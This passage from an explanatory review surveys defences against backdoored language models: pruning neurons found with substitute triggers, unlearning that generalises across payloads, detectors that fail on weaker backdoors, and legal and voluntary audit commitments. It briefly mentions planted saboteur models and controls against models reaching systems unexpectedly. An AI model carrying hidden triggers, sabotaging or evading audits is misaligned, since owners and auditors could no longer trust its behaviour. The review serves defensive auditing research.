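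Li and colleagues use their substitute triggers to find the neurons that the backdoor relies on. They compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain a substitute trigger, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on requests without one, $A_{\text{normal}}$. If both are positive, the method selects the neuron when

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda,$$

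where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are thresholds. In some matrices it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor.

This changed only about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four kinds of attack, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The exception was Llama-2-7B, where the original triggers still worked about 10% of the time. The defender's task was also somewhat easier than in practice, because the threshold for accepting a substitute trigger depended on how well the original one worked, which a real owner wouldn't know.

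In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others with different payloads. They put eight backdoors into each model, then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the backdoors that switched the text to German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on ordinary text had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always survived the removal of other kinds.

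The two studies of removing backdoors by training address different kinds of uncertainty about the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues varied the trigger's form but mostly kept the payload the same. Bouger and colleagues varied the payload, but all their triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore such phrases. It's unclear how well either method would work if the defender knew nothing about the trigger or the payload.

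A repair can also make what remains of a backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had ranked TrojAI's language models perfectly and tested them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. After a repair, the auditor should therefore test any recovered trigger and its variants directly instead of relying on another scan. Even if a trigger works only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

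### Legal requirements and voluntary promises

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has binding rules relevant to these audits, although it does not require a particular backdoor scan. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. They must also monitor their systems in use and have them reassessed after a substantial modification. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must test the models adversarially and protect them against cyberattacks. These duties take effect at different times.

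US guidance is mostly voluntary. The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to keep monitoring the pre-trained models they build on. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad recommend checking hashes and signatures, and fully evaluating an updated model before deploying it. Reese and colleagues, who include NIST staff, advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend provenance checks, filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

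Some companies publish information about their audits or training data. Anthropic has reported how its auditing agents performed and how well a lighter version of its pre-release audit caught planted saboteurs. SK Telecom has named several of the public datasets behind A.X K2. Such reports help outsiders judge a company's methods, but they don't show whether a particular released checkpoint is free of backdoors.

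In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month to check the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to announce by then a process for introducing internal controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

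The promises add dates to an accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee at each company will aim to meet by the end of January to review compliance. None of the commitments Stan lists covers whether the auditors will get the training data, weights or earlier checkpoints that many audit methods need.
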